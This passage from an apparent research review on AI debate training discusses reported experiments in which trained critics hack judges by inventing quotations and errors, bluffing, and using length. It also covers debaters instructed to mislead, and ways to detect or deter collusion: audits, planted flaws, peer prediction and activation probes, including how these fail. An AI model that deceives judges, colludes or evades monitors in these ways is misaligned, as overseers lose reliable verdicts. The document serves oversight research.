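Elasky and colleagues' untrained critics tended to approve wrong answers. By contrast, the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained often conceded early in training but rarely did so later. Its usual instructions were to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, while another version asked for the strongest possible evidence against the solution. Critics ended up behaving the same way under both versions because both received a reward of 1 − *r*.

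The trained critic had two main tactics. It pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, and the judge found these criticisms convincing. It also complained about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex. These complaints occasionally won it a vote or two but seldom a majority. In one transcript, the proposer correctly solved a problem about logarithms in a geometric sequence, but the critic claimed the solution mishandled the case where the first term is zero. The judge worked through the case and dismissed the objection.

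A true objection can also mislead a judge that has to rule on the final answer. Suppose the proposer answers 704 but never explains why there are *k* + 2 possible orders when *k* of the first seven letters remain. The critic can truthfully point out the gap. To know whether the gap matters, the judge would have to solve the problem independently, which is much harder than checking one step.

In preliminary runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues found that the critic's critiques became much longer and it soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. Even at 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold text for emphasis and sometimes dominated the debate, although the proposer's accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking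 by default unless the players are restricted.

A critic that always wins can harm training as much as one that never gives a critique. If the judge rejects every solution, the answers 128 and 704 both earn 0, so training does not favour either one.

The order 5-9-2 fits into a sentence, but a mistake deep inside a long proof may need a longer explanation than the 150-word limit allows. A critic that can't make such an objection convincing within the limit gets a higher reward for raising a simpler one, even if it is less important. Like penalties for objecting, the limit is most likely to suppress the objections that a weak judge most needs.

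The critic behaved worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning. It relied mainly on what they call "audacious bluffs", such as inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. Its valid objections were nearly always about copying mistakes. The weakened judge was easily swayed. Allowing the proposer to reply made this judge attend more to the mathematics and raised its accuracy nearly to that of the ordinary judge without a reply. But the replies did not make the debaters more honest, and the proposer became more accusatory.

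Such tactics may be easy to learn because a bluff that works on one solution will probably work on others. Judge hacking developed faster when Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of their training problems. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses vary less from question to question than the mathematical skills needed to answer them.

Kenton and colleagues compare their experiment with a concurrent one in which the critic hacked the judge more severely. That experiment used easier competition problems, most of which its model could already solve, and limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. The critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emotive language whether or not they were right, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In a version with more turns, the critic first called the solution correct, then attacked it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer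 reply. A developer who read only the opening turns might have mistaken the critic's early agreement for collusion.

Even so, the proposer's answers became more accurate during training. This is possible because the proposer learns from the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. In the table above, the judge gives the correct verdict on only 53 of 100 answers when an aggressive critic misleads it, compared with 77 when the critic is mostly silent. But with the aggressive critic, it accepts 40 per cent of right answers and 8 per cent of wrong ones, a difference of 32 points, compared with about 11 points with the silent critic. As Arcadia Alignment notes, the judge's signal only has to be informative on average for the proposer to improve. An aggressive critic may therefore damage the proposer's training less than a silent one, provided that the judge still accepts right answers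 more often than wrong ones.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments largely to the easier problems, which left their rivals' model little to learn. The experiments also differed in their models, training methods, and restrictions on the critic. It would take a more controlled comparison to say which of these made the hacking worse.

### Draws, fixed critics and critics rewarded for the truth

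Changing the game might produce a less combative critic. In some preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues allowed draws, and in others they replaced the critic being trained with a fixed model. Neither change worked better than training without a critic, and some runs did worse. They conclude that the critic has to learn along with the proposer.

The paper does not explain why draws failed. It may have been easier for the critic to get half a point by confusing the judge than to win, but the reported results can't confirm this.

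The failure of fixed critics is harder to reconcile with Arcadia Alignment's experiment, where an ordinary prompted critic worked about as well as one selected for persuasiveness. This may be because Arcadia's proposer could only choose among 50 solutions it had already written, while a proposer in training can keep developing new ways to exploit the judge that a fixed critic never learns to expose. The tasks and judges also differed, and the evidence from training is only preliminary. It would be worth finding out whether fixed critics can work, because they cannot learn to hold back criticism of the proposer.

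Kenton and colleagues also tried to improve the verdicts without using a critic. They had the judge choose the better of two solutions, hoping that a correct solution would make the flaws in a wrong one more obvious. But the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness, and hacking developed faster than in the ordinary runs. Having the proposer divide its solution into short numbered steps did not help either, as accuracy peaked lower and then fell rapidly.

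The trained critic's early lack of progress raised a different question. It might have reached the limit of its ability, or it might have been unable to use what it knew. To investigate, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on solutions from a fixed proposer and used the answer key to calculate the reward. They tried two rules:

- The critic earned reward for judging the solution correctly itself. It learned to do this reasonably well.
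- The critic earned reward when the judge reached the correct verdict after reading its comments. Its reward increased only slowly.

The model learned to recognise wrong answers but had trouble convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or that the judge may have been too unlikely to change its verdict. The critic's task was also harder than in ordinary debate, because the critic had to defend right answers as well as attack wrong ones.

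This critic made slow progress even though it had no incentive to protect the proposer. When a critic's reward levels off, it therefore makes sense to consider whether the judge is the cause before suspecting collusion or exploration hacking. However, a judge that hardly responds to critiques can also make collusion easier, because the critic loses little reward by staying silent.

### Debaters told to mislead the judge

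The critics described so far had no reason to want a wrong answer accepted. In a further set of runs, Kenton and colleagues supplied something like a reason through the instructions. They told the proposer to give wrong answers and, in some runs with the weakened judge, also told the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. The rewards remained opposed, so the critic's instructions and its reward sometimes conflicted:

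| Proposer's answer | What the critic's instructions called for | What the critic's reward favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Defending it | Attacking it |
| Right | Attacking it | Attacking it |

In the runs where the answer was wrong, both debaters had instructions to get it accepted, so these runs came closest to testing collusion in the experiment.

At first the debaters mostly followed their instructions. The proposer gave wrong answers, and the critic often missed obvious errors or conceded to faulty mathematics. As training continued, the proposer began to ignore its instructions and solve the problems properly. Its peak accuracy roughly matched that of debaters without the misleading instructions. The judge did worse, however, because the critic kept inventing errors in the proposer's arithmetic and the judge kept believing it.

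These results fit the argument for opposed rewards, including its limits. Training discouraged the critic from defending wrong answers, because doing so lowered its reward. But training did nothing to stop the critic from inventing flaws in right answers, and this behaviour survived because it earned reward whenever the judge was convinced.

The proposer's return to correct answers does not by itself show that the critic's reward stopped the two from colluding, because proposers with the same instructions also recovered when there was no critic. Kenton and colleagues think that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. Debate still had an advantage with the weakened judge, since the proposer without a critic later began to hack the judge.

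Kenton and colleagues call these instructions a relatively mild test. A model can learn to disregard an instruction without changing its goals, and they estimate that a proposer without a critic learned to do so in about a fifth of the training. The model also had no evident reason to seek a wrong verdict beyond following the prompt, whereas a model with a strong goal of its own would lose something by giving it up. There is therefore no reason to think that *G*, the value the model placed on getting a wrong answer accepted, was large.

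The instructed debaters also weren't careful to prevent training from removing their behaviour. The proposer sometimes revealed in its solution that it was supposed to give a wrong answer, and exploration hacking would require far more consistency than that.

The debaters also did not meet the coordination condition for collusion. Each tried to mislead the judge because its own instructions told it to, without needing to expect anything from the other. Nothing in the results suggests that the proposer gave wrong answers because it expected the critic to stay silent, or that the critic conceded in return for a favour.

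Brown, Kirch and colleagues also used a prompt to instruct debaters to lie and collude on one topic during training. Accuracy improved slowly on that topic, but the debaters agreed less often there than on other topics, so the researchers ruled out collusion as the cause of the slow improvement.

In these training experiments, opposed rewards have so far produced critics that attack too much, and false objections have been the main problem for the judge. None of the experiments started with debaters that aimed for a wrong verdict for its own sake and had learned to rely on each other to get it. To test this, researchers could first train a shared aim into the models, remove any instructions that mention it, and then begin debate training. They would need to measure the judge's accuracy separately on questions the aim concerns, because a critic could raise the average by exposing flaws elsewhere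 while still protecting the few wrong answers that served its aim.

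## Protocol rules meant to make collusion unprofitable

If debaters can collude despite opposed rewards, a developer needs to know when a critic would gain from staying silent. Economists studied this question decades before AI debate, using the example of a supervisor who takes bribes. Their answer is a minimum reward for exposing a flaw. This applies only when the proposer bribes the critic, so researchers have suggested other rules for cases where the debaters share an aim, the critic doesn't look hard enough, or nobody can find the flaw in an argument.

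### The price of a critic's silence

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the economist Jean Tirole analysed an organisation with an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The supervisor may find evidence about the worker that the owner cannot see, and can hide it but not forge it. The worker will pay the supervisor to stay silent, up to the amount the evidence would cost him. The owner therefore has to make reporting the evidence worth more to the supervisor than the bribe.

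In a debate, let *g* be the reward that the proposer gains when the critic hides a flaw, and *k* the fraction of it that the proposer can pass on to the critic. A deal is not worth making if

critic's extra reward for exposing the flaw ≥ *k* × *g*

In the office problem, the critic's silence raises the proposer's expected reward from 0.2 to 0.9, so *g* is 0.7. If half of that gain can reach the critic (*k* = 0.5), exposing the flaw must earn the critic at least 0.35 more than silence. A constant-sum reward gives the critic 0.7 more, which is enough for every *k* up to 1, though at *k* = 1 the critic is indifferent between the two.

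Debaters in training cannot transfer reward to each other, but they might return favours after swapping roles. If the critic counts the next debate *d* times as much as this one, the returned favour is worth 0.7*d*, so *k* equals *d*. A developer could lower *k* by drawing each critic's partner at random from a pool of models, so that the critic would rarely meet the one that owed it a favour. This would work less well if the pool consisted of copies of one model, because any of them might return the favour. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, who extended Tirole's analysis in the 1990s, studied another obstacle to deals, which is that colluders may hide information from each other as well as from their employer.

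The developer could leave a safety margin by increasing the critic's reward. Suppose the critic receives *R* whenever the judge rejects an answer. A true objection to 128 raises the chance of rejection by 0.7, so it earns the critic 0.7*R* on average, which matches the largest possible bribe when *R* equals *k*. But the critic can also object falsely to 704. Suppose a false objection raises the chance of rejection by 0.2 and brings an average penalty of 0.15, because someone occasionally discovers that it is false.

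| *R* | True objection earns | Prevents bribery if *k* is | False objection earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | at most 0.5 | −0.05 |
| 0.75 | 0.53 | at most 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 (as in constant-sum debate) | 0.70 | at most 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.40 | at most 2, so always | 0.25 |

With these numbers, any *R* above 0.75 makes false objections profitable. A larger penalty would allow a larger *R*, but only if someone can establish which objections are false. Penalising every objection avoids that problem but discourages true objections that the judge finds hard to follow. In Tirole's model, the owner does not face this choice because the supervisor cannot forge evidence. The order 5-9-2 is close to unforgeable evidence because the judge can check it, but a complaint that the proof lacks rigour is not.

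The model covers transfers of reward but not shared aims. If the critic has its own reasons to want the judge to accept 128, the proposer doesn't have to transfer any reward to it. Debaters may not need to negotiate either. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a review of sixty years of work on incentives, points out that learning can itself lead AI agents to collude without communicating. The classical theory does not capture this, because it deals with whether a group could gain by agreeing to misreport what its members know.

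### Using one biased agent to correct another

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) extend this kind of economics to AI agents whose aims and abilities the designer does not know. They assume, much as Tirole did, that an agent can hide an ability but not fake one. They prove several results about using one agent to discipline another, but do not model side payments or collusion.

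In one of these results, two agents each choose a number, and the designer wants both to choose the true value. Suppose one agent prefers numbers that are 0.3 too high and the other prefers numbers that are 0.3 too low. With no further incentive, each is off by 0.3. Bergemann and colleagues construct rewards that depend on the gap between the two numbers. The gap reveals both biases, and the rewards cancel them almost completely. Each agent's remaining error is

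(η / 2) × (difference between the two biases)

where η is a positive number that the designer can make as small as it likes. With η at 0.1, each agent is off by only 0.03.

The proof requires that the agents' biases point in opposite directions and that the designer know how one bias determines the other. If both agents preferred numbers 0.3 too high, they would choose the same number. The rewards are designed on the assumption that a gap of zero means neither agent is biased, so they would leave the error uncorrected. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) relies on a similar condition, that the misaligned parts of the agents' aims roughly cancel out when suitably weighted, so neither result covers two debaters that want the same wrong answer.

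A weak monitor may be able to detect a strong agent's bias but have a bias of its own. If the monitor can choose the agent's rewards freely, it will steer the agent toward the monitor's own goals. Bergemann and colleagues show that the designer can prevent this by restricting the monitor to a menu of reward schemes, one for each bias the agent might have. Each scheme also offers a large reward for certain extreme actions. The agent benefits from taking these actions only if the monitor has misreported the agent's bias, and they harm the monitor more than the misreport could have helped it. The monitor therefore reports honestly, and the designer only needs to know an upper limit on the monitor's bias.

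This guarantee is much stronger than the one constant-sum debate offers, but it depends on the agent taking the extreme actions when the monitor lies. If the agent and monitor cooperated, the agent could avoid those actions and the monitor could misreport safely.

### Training the critic separately

A simpler precaution is to give the critic its own weights, so that rewarding the proposer for misleading the judge doesn't also change the critic. The developer can then train the critic on different data, or reset it to an earlier version if it stops objecting.

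Training two copies of one model separately does not change the aims and blind spots they share from the start. Using a critic from another model family should reduce these similarities, but not remove them.

Kenton and colleagues' unsuccessful runs with a fixed critic are weak evidence about whether giving the debaters separate weights helps, because a critic trained separately can still adapt to the proposer, unlike a fixed one. A more informative experiment would give both debaters the same hidden aim, then train some pairs with shared weights and others with separate weights. If separation helps, critics with their own weights should start exposing the relevant flaws sooner than critics that share weights with the proposer.

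### Audits and planted flaws

In an audit, the developer picks debates at random, finds the right answer using a method that takes more resources, and penalises any critic that let a wrong answer pass. Unlike the bribery model, auditing also works against debaters that share an aim, because the penalty doesn't depend on why the critic was silent.

Suppose again that the critic values the acceptance of a wrong answer at *G*, where winning a debate is worth 1. Silence is then worth 0.7(*G* − 1) more to it than exposing the flaw. If the developer audits a share *a* of debates and the penalty is *F*, the critic does better by speaking when

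*a* × *F* > 0.7 × (*G* − 1)

When *G* is 3, the right-hand side is 1.4, so a penalty of 10 requires auditing more than 14 per cent of debates, and a penalty of 100 requires auditing more than 1.4 per cent. The audits also have to penalise false objections, since otherwise the critic could avoid the penalty by objecting to everything.

A large penalty with few audits could deter a critic that knows the rules and calculates its expected reward, but a penalty affects training only when it is actually applied. Suppose the debaters collude in 10 out of 10,000 debates and the developer audits 1.4 per cent of all debates. The chance that the developer audits even one of those 10 is about 13 per cent, so the penalty will probably never affect the critic's weights.

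Audits also assume that the developer can find the right answer with enough effort, which nobody can do for the questions where debate is most useful. The developer would have to audit easier questions and hope that the critic behaves the same way on the hard ones, but a critic that could tell them apart might be honest only where an audit was possible.

Planted flaws, which helped to train CriticGPT, can also be an easier way to audit a critic. For example, the developer could change *k* + 2 to *k* + 1 in a correct solution to the office problem, which changes the answer from 704 to 576. A critic that approves the altered solution has either missed the error or withheld it.

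A planted flaw can reveal collusion only if it resembles a mistake the critic would want to protect. A critic covering for its partner has no reason to hide an error the partner did not intend, and might even be eager to expose it, since doing so earns reward and builds a good record. Planting flaws in the partner's own solutions makes them look more like mistakes worth protecting, but the critic may still recognise that a flaw serves no purpose it shares with its partner.

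The number of planted flaws also limits what the developer can detect. If a critic that honestly finds 80 per cent of them begins to find only 70 per cent, a test with 64 planted flaws would show a drop of two standard errors, which is enough to arouse suspicion. To detect a drop to 79 per cent with the same confidence, the developer would need 6,400 planted flaws. Such tests can therefore reveal a critic that often withholds objections, but not one that withholds them only on a few important questions.

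### Paying critics for predictions

Under market making, which Evan Hubinger proposed in *AI Safety via Market Making* (2020), one model predicts what the judge will believe after reading all the arguments, much as the price in a prediction market predicts an outcome. The critic earns reward for moving this prediction. If the predicted chance that the judge accepts 128 falls from 90 to 20 per cent when the critic mentions 5-9-2, the critic earns 0.7. The predictor earns reward for accuracy, so it gradually learns to allow for objections before it sees them, and the developer can then use its predictions as verdicts.

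This removes the proposer's reason to bargain for the critic's silence, because the predictor has no answer to defend. It might also discourage the constant attacks seen in debate training, since the critic can get as much reward for supporting a right answer as for attacking a wrong one. But the method still works only if the judge finds true arguments more convincing than false ones. It's also unclear whether training would stabilize. Once the prediction accounts for 5-9-2, the critic gets no reward for mentioning it. If the critic then stops mentioning it, the judge goes back to accepting 128 and the prediction becomes wrong again. Hubinger presented the idea without experiments.

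Peer prediction is meant for questions where nobody knows the right answer. Several critics examine the same solution separately, and each is rewarded based on how its report compares with another critic's. The simplest rule gives both critics a reward of 1 if they agree and 0 otherwise. Suppose half of all solutions are flawed and each critic independently judges 80 per cent of them correctly. Honest critics agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so each receives an average reward of 0.68. If both report "no flaw" every time, each receives 1. Neither can do better by changing its report alone, so the critics can settle on the same uninformative report.

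A more careful scoring rule can make honesty the best response to honesty. Bergemann and colleagues give an example that translates easily to critics. Half of all answers are right, and then neither of two critics finds a flaw. When the answer is wrong, exactly one of them finds it. The developer accepts the answer only if neither reports a flaw, and the critics' scores are:

| | The other reports no flaw | The other reports a flaw |
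|---|---|---|
| Critic reports no flaw | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Critic reports a flaw | 1 | −1 |

If the other critic is honest, a critic that has found a flaw has an expected score of 1 if it reports the flaw and 7/9 if it hides it. A critic that has found no flaw has an expected score of 5/9 if it says so and 1/3 if it invents one. Honesty raises the expected score by 2/9 in both cases, and the designer can scale up all the scores until this margin outweighs the critics' other incentives. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a similar scheme works for any number of agents, provided that different kinds of agent hold different beliefs about the others and the designer knows those beliefs. They show that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by deviating alone, but not that it is the only equilibrium.

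The example is also open to collusion. Honest critics earn 2/3 on average. If the critics instead agree to always report no flaw, each earns 7/9 every time, and the developer accepts every wrong answer. The agreement requires some trust, because a critic that broke it by reporting a flaw would earn 1. Laffont and Martimort found a related problem in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (2000). When agents have correlated information, a designer can achieve the ideal outcome by scoring their reports against each other, but generally not if the agents can collude.

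Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a different remedy in 2013. They take the rate at which critics agree on the same question and subtract the rate at which they agree on different questions. Two critics that always report no flaw then earn 1 − 1 = 0, while the honest critics in the first example earn 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18. This removes the reward for giving the same report every time, but critics can still collude by objecting to every long solution and approving every short one. If half of the solutions are long, they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, more than the honest critics. They might arrive at this strategy together or each learn it separately, because length is easier to recognise than correctness.

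Some evidence suggests that peer prediction can work for language models. According to Bergemann and colleagues, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used it to choose training examples for a model that had been trained to deceive, and recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost. An expert model estimated how well one model's answer should predict another's, and the method worked better when the participating models were larger relative to the expert. This is encouraging for weak supervision, but it doesn't show what models would do if they had learned to coordinate their reports.

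### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Obfuscated arguments, one of the obstacles in Buhl and colleagues' safety case, can defeat even a critic that is trying to win. Suppose a dishonest proposer claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly check that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. The proposer divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that the factor isn't in it. One of these claims must be false, but neither debater knows which.

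In the recursive debates that Irving and colleagues envisaged, the critic would have to choose a range to dispute, the proposer would divide that range into ten smaller ones, and so on. A critic that can't say where the error is has to guess. Its chance of being right is 1 in 10 in each round, or 1 in 1,000 over three rounds, so it will almost certainly lose. Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020, after it had arisen naturally in experiments with debate. Such a critic could look to the judge much like one that was colluding.

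Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to solve this by letting the critic express uncertainty. They call the proposer the prover and the critic the estimator. In simplified form, the protocol works like this:

1. The prover states whether a claim is true, and the estimator gives the probability that it is. The prover earns a small reward if its answer matches a random draw made with this probability.
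2. The prover states whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including to their possible combinations.
4. These probabilities imply a new probability for the main claim. If it differs from the earlier one in the direction that the prover stated, the prover earns the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses that amount.
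5. The prover chooses one of the subclaims, and the process repeats from step 2.
6. In the last round, the judge checks a claim directly, and this verdict takes the place of the new probability.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. In the prime-number example, the estimator can say that the main claim is certainly false and that each of the ten subclaims is 90 per cent likely to be true. These estimates are consistent, because exactly one subclaim is false and each is equally likely to be it. Suppose the prover chooses a range and says that 90 per cent is too low. If the judge could check this range, the prover would gain 0.1 with probability 0.9 and lose 0.9 with probability 0.1, which averages to zero. The prover can profit only by knowing more than the estimator about where the factor is.

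Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can always find probabilities that keep a dishonest prover from gaining much on average, and that it doesn't need much more computation than the prover. However, the bound on its computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per step. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but over a billion for ten. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so the protocol can still reward a wrong answer to some of them.

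An honest prover needs a further condition, *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug support it, and the conclusion is that most studies do. Overturning the conclusion requires overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. By contrast, if a proof has ten steps that must all be right, a 1 per cent chance of error at each step can add up to a 10 per cent chance that the conclusion is wrong, so ρ is 10, the largest possible value for ten subclaims.

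Without stability, a dishonest estimator could spread a large error over many subclaims, and the prover would gain very little by pointing to any one of them. The rewards therefore grow by a factor of ρ each round, so an honest prover who catches the estimator late in the debate more than recovers its earlier losses. Getting a useful training signal takes on the order of ρᵈ debates, where *d* is the number of rounds. With three rounds, ρᵈ is 64 when ρ is 4 and 1,000 when ρ is 10.

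The estimator's guarantee does not require stability, so the protocol is designed to fail by rejecting good arguments rather than accepting bad ones. This is a reasonable choice for safety, but it could exclude much of mathematics, where one wrong step can invalidate a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters prove mathematical subclaims in a computer-checkable form. They corrected the definition of stability in a July 2026 revision because the original led to an error in the main theorem.

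The protocol addresses obfuscation by competing debaters, but it seems to offer little protection if they share an aim. Suppose the estimator assigns a probability of 1 to a false claim, and the prover says in every round that the estimates are about right. No further reward is transferred, so the estimator loses only the small reward that the prover earned at the start. With three rounds and a ρ of 4, this is 1/256, or about 0.004, while up to 1 is at stake in the final round. In the constant-sum debate about 128, the critic gave up 0.7 by staying silent. Even a weak shared aim would therefore be enough to keep the estimator quiet, unless the developer scaled up all the rewards. The rules also don't restrict what else the debaters' accurate statements may convey, which is the problem that Holland and colleagues raise.

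### Training a prover and an estimator

The theorem applies to debaters that have found nearly the best strategies, but training may not produce such debaters. In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models with the protocol. They used questions about long passages of text. Separate copies of a small Llama model, at first one with a billion parameters, served as prover and estimator. Larger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge and checked the final subclaims.

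The estimator did not learn from the debate rewards themselves. Guan and Hou trained it to minimise its squared error:

(truth − estimated probability)²

where the truth is 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one, according to the larger models. The prover learned by reinforcement learning and earned reward for finding subclaims on which the estimator was wrong and for leading the debate to a correct answer.

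Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and its errors varied widely throughout training. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. In a sample debate from a 3-billion-parameter version, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50 per cent at every level. After four days of training, an 8-billion-parameter version showed no clear improvement either.

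Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's assumptions broke down in four ways: the estimator's probabilities were inaccurate, the subclaims drifted from the original claim, the prover did not learn to respond to the estimator, and the judge's verdicts were unreliable. They see a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, which matters because a good equilibrium is of no use if the models never reach it.

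In their abstract, Guan and Hou go further and say that the agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses. This is hard to reconcile with a prover that barely changed. They updated the prover only once every five training iterations, or about 20 times in the main run of up to 100 iterations. They also acknowledge that the small models and shallow debates probably contributed to the failure, and that they did not test obfuscated arguments. The experiment shows that these models could not learn the protocol under these conditions. It remains open whether more capable models could learn it, and whether it would then defeat obfuscation.

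### Looking for collusion inside the model

If the rules fail to prevent collusion, a developer might still detect it with an *activation probe*. This is a small classifier that takes as input a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing and writing text, instead of the text itself. Rose and colleagues reported that such probes could distinguish colluding groups of agents from honest ones almost perfectly. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found that the probes mostly detected something other than collusion.

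Mohsin and Rahman simulated 2,500 committee discussions, in which three to eight AI agents debated two options and then voted. In the collusion cases, some agents had secret instructions to steer the group toward the worse option. They also simulated 1,476 discussions about whether to accept a code change. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen colluder higher than a randomly chosen non-colluder. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

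They identified three ways in which earlier tests had been misleading:

- **The outcome gives the answer away.** If the detector examines a discussion after the vote, it can simply look for votes for the worse option. A rule that did only this scored 0.990. Before the vote, it detected nothing.
- **The probe detects the instruction.** In earlier tests, every colluder had instructions to collude and no honest agent did. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instructions but refused to follow them. The published probe could not tell these agents from colluders (0.46). A probe trained to separate the two scored 1.00, but only 0.61 once the researchers removed the instructions from the text the model was processing.
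- **The public discussion contains little evidence.** In 57 per cent of the attempts to collude, no colluder argued for the worse option in public before the vote. A probe that beats a monitor reading only the public messages may therefore just have access to more information.

Some signal remained after these corrections. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the same instructions, told them they could choose whether to collude, and trained a probe to distinguish colluders from refusers. With the instructions removed, the probe did so with an AUROC of 0.73. When set to flag 1 per cent of honest discussions, the best version caught 45 per cent of collusion attempts. More training examples did not help, and the worst false alarms came from agents coordinating honestly.

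In another test, some agents had the goal of steering the committee trained into their weights, and no instructions mentioned it. The probe that relied mainly on instructions still ranked these agents well above honest ones (0.995), which suggests that it detects an active goal and not only particular words. But at the threshold set earlier, it also raised false alarms in 21 to 28 per cent of the honest discussions. The probe trained on agents' decisions raised none but caught only 14 per cent of the colluding groups.

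These agents were members of committees, not debaters with opposed rewards, and most of them colluded because they were told to. The probe did no better than chance on the agents from Shi, Zhang and Yang's experiment, which had begun approving each other's work without being told to collude. A classifier that counted words scored 0.89 on the same agents, because they discussed their plans openly. Detection also became less reliable when agents knew about the monitor.

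A probe this weak could still help a developer decide which debates to audit. Suppose debaters collude in 100 out of 100,000 debates, and the probe works as well on them as it did on the committees, catching 45 per cent of collusion and wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest debates. It would flag 45 collusive debates and 999 honest ones. Only about 4 per cent of the flagged debates would be collusive, far too few to penalise debaters on a flag alone. But auditing all 1,044 flagged debates would uncover 45 cases of collusion, while auditing the same number at random would uncover about one. The developer should still audit some debates at random, because penalising only flagged debates would favour debaters that collude without being flagged.
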